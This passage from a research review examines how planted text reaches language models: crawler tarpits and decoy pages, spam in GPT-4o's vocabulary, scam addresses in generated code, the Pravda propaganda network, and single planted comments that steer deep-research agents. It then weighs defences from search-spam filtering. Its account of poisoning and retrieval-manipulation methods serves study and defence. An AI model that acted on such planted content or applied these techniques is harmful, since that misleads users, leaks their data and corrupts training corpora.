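The last row looks low because only 28 percent of the unfiltered pages were in English. If all the pages that passed FineWeb's filters were English, the pass rate for English pages was about 31 percent, nearly five times the rate for Nepenthes. The critics are therefore mostly right about gibberish under FineWeb and C4. DCLM's filters kept few pages of any kind, but they kept a higher share of Nepenthes pages than of real ones. The blogger's home-made maze got through more often than Nepenthes, with 69 percent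 of its archived pages passing FineWeb's filters.

Faulty code is harder to catch. A reconstruction of the filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. The filters checked the code's form, not whether it worked. But StarCoder2's makers collected code from shared repositories, so Poison Fountain's code would reach the filters only if someone uploaded it there. Commercial developers may also test code in ways that these public filters do not.

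### Harm to archives and users

Decoys can also catch crawlers unrelated to AI. United Nations University warns that tarpits may trap search engines and make a website harder to find. Web archives are at risk too. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles preserved by the Internet Archive, according to the digital rights group EFF. EFF is concerned about publishers blocking the archive, but a decoy could do more damage than a block because a researcher might mistake a fluent false page for the real one.

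If decoys did change models, the people who use those models would bear much of the harm. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the danger is greater for specialised systems in places such as hospitals and banks, which often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. A publisher angry at a large AI company could therefore do more harm to a smaller developer that uses the same public archive than to the company itself.

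Schneier predicted an arms race in which scrapers become stealthier and traps more convincing, wasting a lot of energy. Aaron answered similar criticism by saying that AI companies would use enormous amounts of power whether or not he ran Nepenthes. Butler took the objection more seriously, and by default Quixotic prepares its altered pages once, when the owner updates the site, instead of generating new ones for each visitor.

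### Who would stop if crawlers complied

The decoys differ in whether better behaviour would protect a crawler:

| Decoy | Who receives it | How a crawler can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning Well | Crawlers that follow nofollow links | Leave those links alone |
| AI Labyrinth | Visitors that Cloudflare suspects of unauthorised scraping | Obey site rules and identify itself honestly |
| Nepenthes | Any crawler that enters the maze | Obey robots.txt, where the owner has disallowed the maze |
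| Poison Fountain | Crawlers that site owners redirect to the feed | No reliable way on a site that lets it in |

If every AI crawler honoured nofollow, Pickering's copies would no longer reach the crawlers they were meant for, without any change to his site, and AI Labyrinth would have fewer targets. Some Nepenthes users might switch it off, but Aaron told Ars Technica that some of the most exciting people using it were in the "let it burn" category. Poison Fountain's organisers would still consider AI a threat to humanity.

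Other opponents of AI have similarly broad aims. An essay in Stuff (2026) presents data poisoning as civil disobedience and compares it with workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. Some activists don't publish websites at all. Members of one Reddit group invented a story that the American vice president had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that the search engine's AI answers had repeated the story and added that the president had died too. The story appeared in live search answers, which is not evidence that any model had learned it in training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that one such group had 46,000 followers. These activists don't control the robots.txt of the platform they write on, and their objection to AI would remain even if crawlers obeyed it.

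Most online opposition to AI takes forms other than data poisoning. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 Reddit posts about specific measures against AI, such as altering images to disrupt training or detecting machine-written essays. Only 151 of them (4.6 percent) concerned data poisoning, although the researchers classed most posts about poisoned images separately. Their search also missed many measures that did not involve a named tool, such as opting out of training, so the true share was probably lower.

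## Observations of deployed models: spam, scams and propaganda

When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, it can be hard to tell whether it learned the claim in training or retrieved it while answering. Researchers have used several methods to look for adversarial text in released models, and some distinguish these two sources better than others.

| Evidence | Does it rule out retrieval? | What remains uncertain |
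|---|---|---|
| A planted page in a published corpus | Yes | Whether the page changed any model |
| Spam phrases in a model's vocabulary | Yes | How much of the spam stayed in the training corpus |
| A model without web access completes a text almost word for word | Yes | Which copy of the text it learned from |
| A model without web access writes a scam address | Yes | Whether it learned the address or guessed it |
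| A chatbot with web access repeats a false claim | No | Whether training contributed at all |

Published corpora give the most direct evidence of exposure. Zhang and colleagues traced the Nepenthes page in FineWeb to a single visit by Common Crawl's crawler, because the timestamps of the page and the visit matched to the second. Most commercial developers keep their corpora secret, so outsiders have to infer what a model was trained on from its behaviour. Dates can help rule out exposure, since a model whose training data end in December 2023 can't have learned a story invented in 2025.

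### Gambling and pornography in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Before training a model, a developer builds its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which the model splits text. The usual method starts with single bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the list, and repeats the search. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can become one entry if enough pages repeat it. The vocabulary therefore shows what was common in the sample, even if nobody outside the company has seen the sample.

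In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the vocabulary that OpenAI's GPT-4o shares with later models, including GPT-5. Six experts in fields such as Chinese linguistics and sociology labelled every entry longer than two Chinese characters, more than 1,600 in all. They sometimes needed a search engine, because a harmless-looking phrase such as "green grass" can be the name of pornographic software. The researchers then trained a language model on these labels and used it to check other developers' vocabularies.

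| Vocabulary | Polluted entries | Share of long Chinese entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.2 | 6 | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 773 entries, 459 concerned gambling and 219 pornography. The rest included phrases such as "free video", which the experts counted because their definition covered "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" content. Gambling and pornography made up about 41 percent of the long Chinese entries. The 773 entries are less than half a percent of the full vocabulary of more than 188,000.

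Retrieval cannot explain these entries, because the developer fixes the vocabulary before the model answers any questions. But the entries do not show that anyone was trying to influence a model. On one news page in mC4, a public multilingual corpus, Zhang and colleagues found the name of a lottery game 67 times, mostly above and below an ordinary article. The repetition looks like keyword stuffing meant for a search engine, and the corpus makers seem to have collected it by accident.

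The vocabulary also does not show how much of this spam GPT-4o learned from, because a developer can build the vocabulary from one sample and then filter the training corpus more strictly. GPT-4o correctly explained only 43.7 percent of the polluted entries, compared with 88.0 percent of normal ones, and often failed even to repeat them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the spam was present in the first stage of training but missing from later stages, although strict filtering before training could have caused the same failures.

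Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate the amount of spam. Frequent strings tend to enter the vocabulary early and get low numbers, so an entry's number is a rough guide to its frequency. From the number for a Japanese pornographic actress's name, they estimated that pages related to her made up 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. When they mixed such pages into the Pile, an open corpus, at 0.5 percent, the name got a similar number (181,497, compared with 185,946 in GPT-4o). However, the Pile is mostly English, so 0.5 percent of that mixture is not the same as 0.5 percent of its Chinese text. In mC4, where they could check the result, they estimated that 3.13 percent of the Chinese text was polluted, and the true figure was 2.14 percent.

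They also report that the actress's name appeared about 2.6 times as often as a Chinese word for "hello". This comparison is misleading because the two entries have almost the same number and the formula multiplies frequency by length. The name has five characters and the greeting two, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024 a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code that the chatbot had written. The user had asked for a script to buy tokens on a trading platform that had no official interface for programs. ChatGPT's code sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam service, and the thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes. They had posted documentation for the service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers use, in words that closely matched this kind of request.

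Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested how often models write such code without web access. They started with two lists of known scam addresses and found 28,570 pages that were still readable. Language models used each page's text to write programming requests that might lead another model to that page. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered about 265,000 of these requests. On average, 4.24 percent of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one of three security services flagged as malicious.

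Programmers making ordinary requests would presumably see a lower rate, because all of these requests came from scam pages and many named the scam. All four models wrote malicious code for 3,150 requests, and 1,991 of those contained a known scam address or domain, which the models could have copied.

Chen and colleagues then ran what they describe as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday risk. They gave seven models released in 2025 a set of 1,377 requests that had led all four earlier models to produce malicious code. About three quarters of the requests did not contain a known scam address. The share of requests that produced malicious code ranged from 12.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3 percent for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1. Gemini's filter blocked 40 percent of the requests, and 22 percent of the programs Gemini completed were malicious.

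The researchers conclude that the models absorbed scam addresses from their training data. The test rules out retrieval, but the models might have guessed the addresses instead. In the paper's main example, the request named a bitcoin service whose name ended in ".IO". The request came from a scam page whose address ended in ".com", yet all four models built an address from the service's name, and three put "api" in front. Chen and colleagues kept the request in their benchmark because the two addresses differed. But a programmer who had never heard of the service could have made the same guess, and xAI's Grok model added a code comment noting that the address was assumed.

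Agreement between the models is hard to interpret for the same reason. All four produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, and Chen and colleagues attribute this overlap to developers crawling the same web. But models that guessed from the same names in the same requests would also produce matching domains. A few of the addresses may not have been scams, since security services sometimes keep flagging a legitimate site after its owner has recovered it from hackers.

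Two further tests could help show whether models memorise malicious addresses or guess them. Researchers could ask for code that uses an invented service and count how often models make up an address from the service's name. They could also check when each malicious domain was registered, because a model can't have learned a domain from training data collected before the domain existed. The answer affects scammers' incentives, since they gain by spreading fake documentation widely if models memorise addresses, but owning a likely address may be enough if models guess.

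In this experiment, GPT-4o's rate of malicious code on the 1,377 requests fell from 50 to 29 percent when it could search the web and had instructions to check its addresses.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin bloggers in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new language model, a French government agency exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year.

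A year later the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, warned that the network's sites seemed to be aimed at AI chatbots more than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The nonprofit's reasoning, as Ridl explains it, is that the sites attract almost no genuine visitors or social media followers, so persuading readers can't be their main purpose.

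Low traffic is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. The operators may also want other websites to cite the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to it in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. Copying articles automatically costs little, so the operators may not need much of a return. They might mainly want to impress whoever pays them, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

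In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that leading chatbots often repeated the network's claims. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test and found far less repetition (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). The NewsGuard figures below come from a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
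| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in an innocent, a leading and a malign wording | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |

The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the gap. A chatbot can answer "no" when asked whether a claim is true, but a malign prompt might ask it to write an article that assumes the claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that innocent and leading prompts had also produced false claims.

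Chatbots may also have improved. In NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), which covers May, they failed to counter the network's claims 24 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent in March. Both figures include answers that avoided the question. In November, a commentator at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of the claims NewsGuard had tested on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots rejected them.

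Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only the Pravda network's version. Three of their 13 questions were about well-known claims, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and no chatbot cited the network in answering those. All 34 answers that cited it were about obscure claims, and only four of those answers used the link to support a falsehood.

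This is good evidence about when chatbots retrieve Pravda pages, but weaker evidence about training. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It may have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that invention was the main cause, because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions.

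Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates almost everything, whereas an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. But when each article costs almost nothing, an operator can also fill voids by publishing everything, without having to find them.

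Reports of the NewsGuard audit sometimes confused training data with retrieved data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to "training data" in its headline, but quotes NewsGuard as saying the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

### Propaganda in Common Crawl and in a model's memory

The Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has looked more directly for propaganda in training data. Its report *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. FineWeb's filters keep an estimated 31 percent of ordinary English pages. At that rate, about 12,000 of the network's pages would reach a training corpus, though removing duplicates could lower that number considerably.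 This is far more than the 250 documents needed for a backdoor, but the articles make many different claims and share no trigger phrase.

DFRLab attributes the network's presence in the archive partly to its robots.txt file and sitemap, which make its articles easy for crawlers to find. Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers much more often than less reputable ones, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that this imbalance may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content.

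To find out whether a model had learned propaganda, DFRLab used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to act as a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. Its training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so they tested other material:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result |
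|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, alleging American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies | Almost word for word |
| Articles from the Russian Doppelgänger campaign's main site | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media | Empty pages, because scripts load the text | Not reproduced |
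| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release of the kind Glassbridge sites carry | Readable, because the text does not need scripts | Almost word for word |

The RT result is strong evidence that Llama trained on a copy of the article, but not that anyone planted the article to get it into training data. RT publishes openly for human readers, and other sites may have copied the text. Llama's ability to complete the article also does not show that its answers to questions about Ukraine would support the article's claims.

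Llama's failure to reproduce Doppelgänger articles is also ambiguous. DFRLab takes it as a sign that archived pages do not always reach the training data. However, models usually memorise text only when it appears many times in their training data, so Llama might have been trained on each article once or twice and still be unable to reproduce it.

Covert networks are also a small part of the government-backed text in training corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million articles from state media, all taken from FineWeb and its multilingual successor. Not all state media is propaganda, but governments can evidently get a lot of text into corpora through outlets they run openly. To test the Pravda network's influence, researchers would need an open model trained on newer data. Ideally, they would compare it with a second model trained on the same corpus without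 the network's pages, and switch off web access for both.

### Who pays for mentions in AI answers

Companies already spend heavily to appear in search results, and some marketers now offer to get them mentioned by AI systems. *LLMO Is in Its Black Hat Era* (2025), published by the search marketing software company Ahrefs, lists the manipulative versions of this work beside their older equivalents. Marketers who once bought links now buy mentions of a brand next to particular keywords. They also build networks of blogs to call a client the best in its field, where they once built them to pass on ranking credit.

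Some of this advice is explicitly about training. Ahrefs quotes suggestions such as "You have to get your brand into LLM training data", and a machine learning engineer at the company begs marketers to stop because "it messes up the dataset". In Common Crawl's *From SEO to AIO* (2025), Stephen Burns, who leads the nonprofit's web intelligence work, urges businesses to allow crawlers on their sites because a model is less likely to search for a brand it hasn't learned about in training. He also recommends publishing the same content on several domains so that some of it survives the processing that turns a crawl into a corpus.

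Burns's argument is plausible, but he supports it with anecdotes. Customers told him that ChatGPT had recommended his motorcycle repair shop. The shop already ranked well in local searches, so ChatGPT may have found it through retrieval. A better test would compare how often a model with web access retrieves two similar brands when only one appears in its training data.

Neither Ahrefs nor Burns gives a price for a mention or describes a contract. Without such records, outsiders can't tell how much buyers pay or whether sellers promise a place in training data. Sellers could rarely prove they had kept such a promise, whereas a screenshot can show a mention in a live answer.

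### One comment that research agents read

The advantage of targeting retrieval is clearest with deep-research agents, AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with sources. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave three open agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17 and 23 percent of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, where users supply the content. The same few pages often came up for many questions on a topic.

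The researchers then tested the effect of adding a promotional sentence, as short as 13 words, to one of these pages. They changed the text only on its way to the agent, not on the real websites. For a given topic, the agent received the altered text in 57 to 76 percent of runs. When it did, 38 to 51 percent of the reports mentioned the promoted name. If the lowest two rates go together, and the highest two, about 22 to 39 percent of all reports would mention it.

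In these tests the agents saw only the short extract shown with each search result. When they received a whole Reddit discussion, where the planted text was at most 4 percent of the content, 30 to 53 percent of the reports still mentioned the name. The simulation left out obstacles that a real comment would face, such as moderators. The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without altering live websites, but 12.1 percent of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research were user-generated pages.

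After an early version of the paper became public, several online communities told the researchers that they had already been targeted by people trying to manipulate AI answers. One of these communities, a Reddit forum on medical supplements, changed its moderation. In a simulation with 460 questions about supplements, altering one page led agents to recommend a made-up compound 10 percent of the time.

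By comparison, shifting a model's preference through training might take about 10,400 planted comments in the corpus, and instruction tuning could then remove most of the effect. A marketer who targets retrieval needs perhaps one well-placed comment, and can check the next day whether it worked by asking the agent a question. Marketers who want quick sales therefore have good reason to target retrieval, but the comments they pay for can still add to the poisoning of training data, because training crawlers may collect them too.

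## Tests of defences in search and in training pipelines

Between 2004 and 2010, researchers tested several defences against search spam on hand-labelled pages and published the error rates. Corpus makers have much less evidence about planted text, so they have to judge how far these findings apply to training data.

### How a link farm raises a page's score

A link farm is a group of pages that a spammer builds to raise the ranking of one target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, calculated how well farms work against PageRank. Under PageRank, every page starts with a small fixed score and receives a share of the score of each page that links to it:

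PageRank of a page = (1 − c)/N + c × sum of (PageRank ÷ number of outgoing links) over all pages that link to it

N is the number of pages on the web, and c is usually 0.85. A page with no incoming links therefore scores 0.15/N.

Suppose a spammer builds 1,000 pages that link only to the target. They raise its score from 0.15/N to about 128/N. The spammer can do better by linking the target back to the farm, because 72 percent of the target's score (0.85 × 0.85) then returns to it. For a farm of b pages, the target's score becomes

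(cb + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

which is about 460/N when b is 1,000. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. Two spammers with farms of this size can each reach 851/N if they link their targets to each other instead of back to the farms. The score then circulates only between the pages they want people to find.

Links from other people's sites also raise the target's score. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call these hijacked links, and their examples include links that spammers leave on unmoderated bulletin boards. If a board's page has a score of 1,500/N and 100 outgoing links, one hijacked link adds as much to the target's score as 100 farm pages. Nofollow can cancel that contribution, but it doesn't affect the farm's own links because the spammer has no reason to mark them.

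The most efficient farms are also the easiest to recognise, because their links are so regular. Another sign is that the target gets nearly all its score from pages with no standing of their own. A search engine can check for this by recalculating PageRank and giving the fixed starting score only to known good pages. A farm's target loses most of its score in the second calculation. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that a method of this kind picked out 25,000 of 31 million sites, and that about 95 percent of those were the targets of very large farms. This figure does not measure how many farms the method missed. Spammers can make their farms less regular, but they then get a lower score from the same number of pages.

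### Spreading trust from hand-checked sites

A farm's power comes from the fixed score that PageRank gives every page. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, removed it for all but a few sites, called seeds, that a person had checked by hand. The rest of the calculation stays the same:

trust of a page = (1 − c) × d + c × sum of (trust ÷ number of outgoing links) over all pages that link to it

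Each seed has a d of 1 divided by the number of seeds, and every other page has a d of zero. A thousand farm pages with no links from trusted sites therefore cannot pass on any trust.

One of the paper's diagrams has four pages and four links, and giving the pages identities shows how the formula works. A new blog links to a university, which is the only seed. The university links to a gardening magazine. The magazine links back to the university and, for a fee, to a lender. The equations are:

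- university = 0.15 + 0.85 × magazine ÷ 2
- magazine = 0.85 × university
- lender = 0.85 × magazine ÷ 2
- new blog = 0

The table compares the solution with the result if the magazine had refused the fee.

| Page | Trust without the paid link | Trust with the paid link |
|---|---|---|
| University | 0.541 | 0.235 |
| Magazine | 0.459 | 0.200 |
| Lender | 0 | 0.085 |
| New blog | 0 | 0 |

One paid link puts the lender ahead of an honest blog that nobody has linked to yet. The university and the magazine lose trust because half of what the magazine passes on now goes to the lender, which does not link to anyone. A link farm can keep trust that a reputable site has supplied, though it cannot create any. If the lender adds a second page of its own and the two link to each other, the lender's trust rises to 0.306, more than the university's.

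TrustRank relies on good sites rarely linking to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as spam links on message boards and spam sites that attract honest links by copying useful documents. Paid links are another exception, because payment gives a good site a reason to link to a bad one.

To test TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues used the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They looked for seeds among sites whose links led to many others, examined 1,250 of them by hand and kept 178. They then ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total scores, so the top group had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. One of the researchers judged 50 sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 613 were good, 135 were spam and the rest were unusable, for example because they were empty or offline.

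TrustRank worked best at the top of the ranking. Its first five groups contained virtually no spam, while spam made up almost 20 percent of the usable sites in PageRank's second group. The results were much weaker lower down. TrustRank's top ten groups contained 55 percent of the good sites in the sample, but 14 percent of the sites in those groups were spam, compared with 18 percent in the whole sample. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad.

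A search engine can tolerate this because few people look past the first page of results. A corpus maker needs text from millions of obscure sites, and a cut-off after the tenth group would have discarded 45 percent of the good sites in the sample. TrustRank also scores sites, not authors, so a comment on the magazine's website would receive the magazine's trust score. It can make a corpus less likely to include text from a spammer's own site, but not text the spammer posts on a reputable one.

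### Classifiers that judge the text

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) looked for spam in the text of the page itself. They hand-labelled 17,168 random English pages from Microsoft's search crawler and found that 13.8 percent were spam. They measured features such as the length of the title, the share of words inside links, and how much a compression program could shrink the page, since repetitive text shrinks more. They also measured how often each short sequence of words occurs on the web, because very common sequences suggested repetition and very rare ones suggested random text.

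The best single feature, compression, found only 27.9 percent of the spam. A decision tree, which sorts pages through a series of yes-or-no tests, combined the features and found 82.1 percent. The best version combined ten trees, each giving more weight to pages that earlier trees had misclassified. It found 86.2 percent of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 good pages, or 1.3 percent. Removing everything it flagged would have cut the share of spam in the sample from 13.8 percent to 2.2 percent.

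At that rate, a spammer would need about seven times as many pages to get the same number past the classifier. Ntoulas and colleagues argued that a filter need not be perfect, as long as it "alters the economic balance for a would-be spammer". They also expected an arms race, because spammers could easily fool some of the measures and would adapt.

Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, measured how spam filtering affected search quality, using a 2009 crawl with about 500 million English pages. Their filter ignored links and divided each page into overlapping four-character fragments. It learned from examples how strongly each fragment suggested spam, then added up the evidence to score each page. An ordinary computer scored all the pages in about 48 hours.

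They trained three versions on different examples and combined their scores:

- One learned from British websites that other researchers had labelled about four years earlier.
- Another learned from 756 pages that one group of the researchers had labelled by hand in less than two and a half hours.
- The third needed no hand labelling. The researchers searched for 1,000 popular terms, such as "britney spears", and treated all the top results as spam because spammers target popular searches. For good examples they used pages from a web directory.

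The combined filter gave a random spam page a higher spam score than a random good page about 95 percent of the time. For the version trained on the old British sites, the figure was 94 percent. Search spam in 2009 evidently still resembled spam from a few years earlier, though spammers had no reason to adapt to this particular filter.

Cormack and colleagues then applied the filter to results that research teams had submitted to a search competition. Before filtering, the systems that searched the full English collection averaged 2.5 relevant pages in their top ten. After the filter removed the 70 percent of pages that looked most like spam, the average rose to about 4.2. Of the 37 submissions listed, 36 improved and one got slightly worse. With filtering, a simple search method that had ranked last scored higher than any system had without it.

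The researchers counted any low-quality page as spam, and a search engine can discard good pages with little harm if it can still fill its first page of results. The 70 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of the web was spam. On a smaller collection of 50 million pages, search quality peaked when the filter removed half of them and declined when it removed more. Someone building a training corpus would lose every good document among the discarded 70 percent.

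### Why planted text is harder to filter than search spam

Search spam made up more than a tenth of the pages that Ntoulas and colleagues sampled, but planted text can be effective even when it is extremely rare. If one page in 100,000 contained planted text, a classifier with the same error rates as theirs would discard about 1,340 good pages out of 100,000 and have an 86 percent chance of catching the planted one. On average, it would discard roughly 1,600 good pages for each planted page it removed. It would probably catch fewer than 86 percent of planted pages, because a short planted comment barely changes the features of a long article.

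A smaller test shows how hard it can be to detect rare poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a set of 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. The researchers tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions of these detectors found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. The examples were contributions to a later stage of training rather than web pages, and about 2 percent were poisoned, a far higher share than a corpus maker should expect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that data poisoning can survive defences that inspect the training data.

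Ntoulas and colleagues' measures of word sequences are suited to detecting repetitive or random text. Fluent decoys such as Poison Fountain's are harder to catch because, as Zhang and colleagues concluded, filters check a document's format but not whether its content is correct. Ntoulas and colleagues hoped to make effective spam more expensive to produce than genuine content, but language models have made that much harder by generating fluent text cheaply.

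Quality filters also discard good text for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier set up like the one for the DCLM corpus. Its examples of good text were explanations and answers to questions, and its examples of bad text were ordinary web pages. The classifier gave many well-written, informative pages a near-zero probability of being high quality. The researchers suspect it had learned to prefer the question-and-answer format, which put news articles at a disadvantage.

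### Treating comments separately

A more precise defence would judge the comments apart from the article. Graf and colleagues suggest that corpus makers either strip comments before extracting the text or filter them separately. They did not test either option, and there appears to be no published test against planted text.

If an extractor removed 95 percent of planted comments, the inclusion probability would fall from 0.13 percent to 0.0065 percent. Getting 250 copies into a corpus would then take 3.8 million attempts instead of 190,000, and at one cent each the cost would rise from $1,900 to $38,000. An extractor that recognised every comment system would stop this route however often the spammer posted, but one that missed a popular system would still let many planted comments through.

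Work on extraction suggests that the task is feasible. *AICC* (2025) used a language model to separate each page's main content from menus, advertisements and other clutter. Models trained on the resulting corpus averaged 50.82 percent on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.61 percent for models trained on FineWeb. Careful extraction can therefore improve model quality, though these scores do not show whether the method would recognise planted comments. Filters made for comments have long existed, and Ntoulas and colleagues cite one from 2005 that used word frequencies to identify spam in blog comments.

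The main drawback of stripping comments is that useful ones are lost, such as the answers that people read forums for. Under the grading instructions in *ReScraper* (2026), users' comments count as main content on forums and question-and-answer pages, so an extractor that stripped all user-written text would fail. A corpus maker could strip comments only from articles and blogs, but spammers could then move to forums.

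Benchmark scores might not show that a corpus has lost useful text. Li and colleagues found that different extractors led to similar average scores on standard tests of language understanding even though they kept very different pages. A corpus maker who removed comments could therefore lose advice that appears nowhere else without seeing any change in those scores. It would be better to measure how much useful text an extractor removes as well as how much planted text.

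### Lower weight for pages open to anyone

Graf and colleagues also propose flagging pages that accept comments without an account, or giving them less weight in training. They have not tested this either. If a developer used such pages a tenth as often as others, a spammer who posted only on them would need about ten times as many copies of a comment to have the same effect.

If Graf and colleagues' figures for comment sections and open posting can be combined, the rule would affect about 0.8 percent of all crawled pages (23 percent of 3.4 percent). The overall loss would be small, but it would include whole articles, even those by bloggers who read every comment before publishing it. A crawler can detect that a form does not require an account, but not easily whether someone moderates the comments.

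Spammers could respond by registering accounts, which takes more effort. Graf and colleagues suggest that site owners make spamming harder by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post, and using moderation tools that check for repetitive comments. WordPress runs so many of the pages with comments that changing its default settings could spread these measures widely, much as software updates once spread nofollow. These measures don't require removing articles from a corpus, but they may discourage honest readers from commenting.

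### Comparing copies of a page over time

Graf and colleagues' third untested proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. Research on search spam gives this some support. Three of the researchers who built the 2006 classifier had found earlier that frequent and extensive changes to a page between visits were a good sign of spam. But those pages changed as a whole, and the proposal would also treat every honest comment as riskier when a crawler first finds it.

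Delaying new text might be more useful than penalising it. A corpus maker could keep a comment only if it appeared in two crawls a few months apart, which would give moderators time to remove spam. That would work well on Wikipedia, where editors reverse most bad edits within a day, but many blogs have nobody checking old posts, so an adversary could easily get planted text through there just by waiting.

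This rule would also delay or exclude new material. More than a quarter of the pages in Common Crawl's November 2025 crawl had new addresses, so there was no earlier copy to compare them with. The corpus maker could keep the articles on those pages and hold back only the comments, but would need an extractor that can tell the two apart.

### Link attributes as evidence

Corpus makers who start from the raw HTML can also use nofollow and `ugc` as evidence about the text. An extractor can use a single `ugc` link to find where a page's comment section begins, and so identify comments without links too. A spammer can't remove the attribute from someone else's site, because the site's software adds it.

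Link attributes such as nofollow would work better as one feature among many than as a rule for removing text. Ntoulas and colleagues' results support this approach, since measures that were weak individually worked well together. Dropping all text near nofollow links would remove passages from Wikipedia, where every link to an outside website carries the attribute. A high share of nofollow links can mean that a page is full of spam or that its owner is cautious.

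The `sponsored` attribute could help identify paid articles, but if it made an article less likely to enter a corpus, advertisers who wanted to influence models would have a reason to omit it. Google's penalties for unmarked paid links would discourage the omission only if the publisher cared about its search ranking. Link attributes would not identify text that spammers plant without links, unless the corpus maker used them to locate the whole comment section.

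Nofollow can also keep links in spam comments from raising the rank of the spammer's site in a crawl. This doesn't directly remove any text, but it takes credit away from good sites that Wikipedia's editors have cited.

### Honouring opt-outs to discourage decoys

Publishers who serve decoys only to crawlers that ignore opt-outs would lose their motive if crawlers honoured the opt-outs. No experiment has measured how many of these publishers would then remove their decoys, so the evidence is mostly what a few of them have said about their aims.

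Honouring publishers' opt-outs excludes good text and adds little protection against poisoning, because existing filters already remove most decoys. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28 percent of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Leaving out restricted sources can also raise the share of unreliable news in a corpus. The case for honouring opt-outs therefore rests much more on consent and copyright than on the number of decoys it would keep out.

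### Ranking the defences

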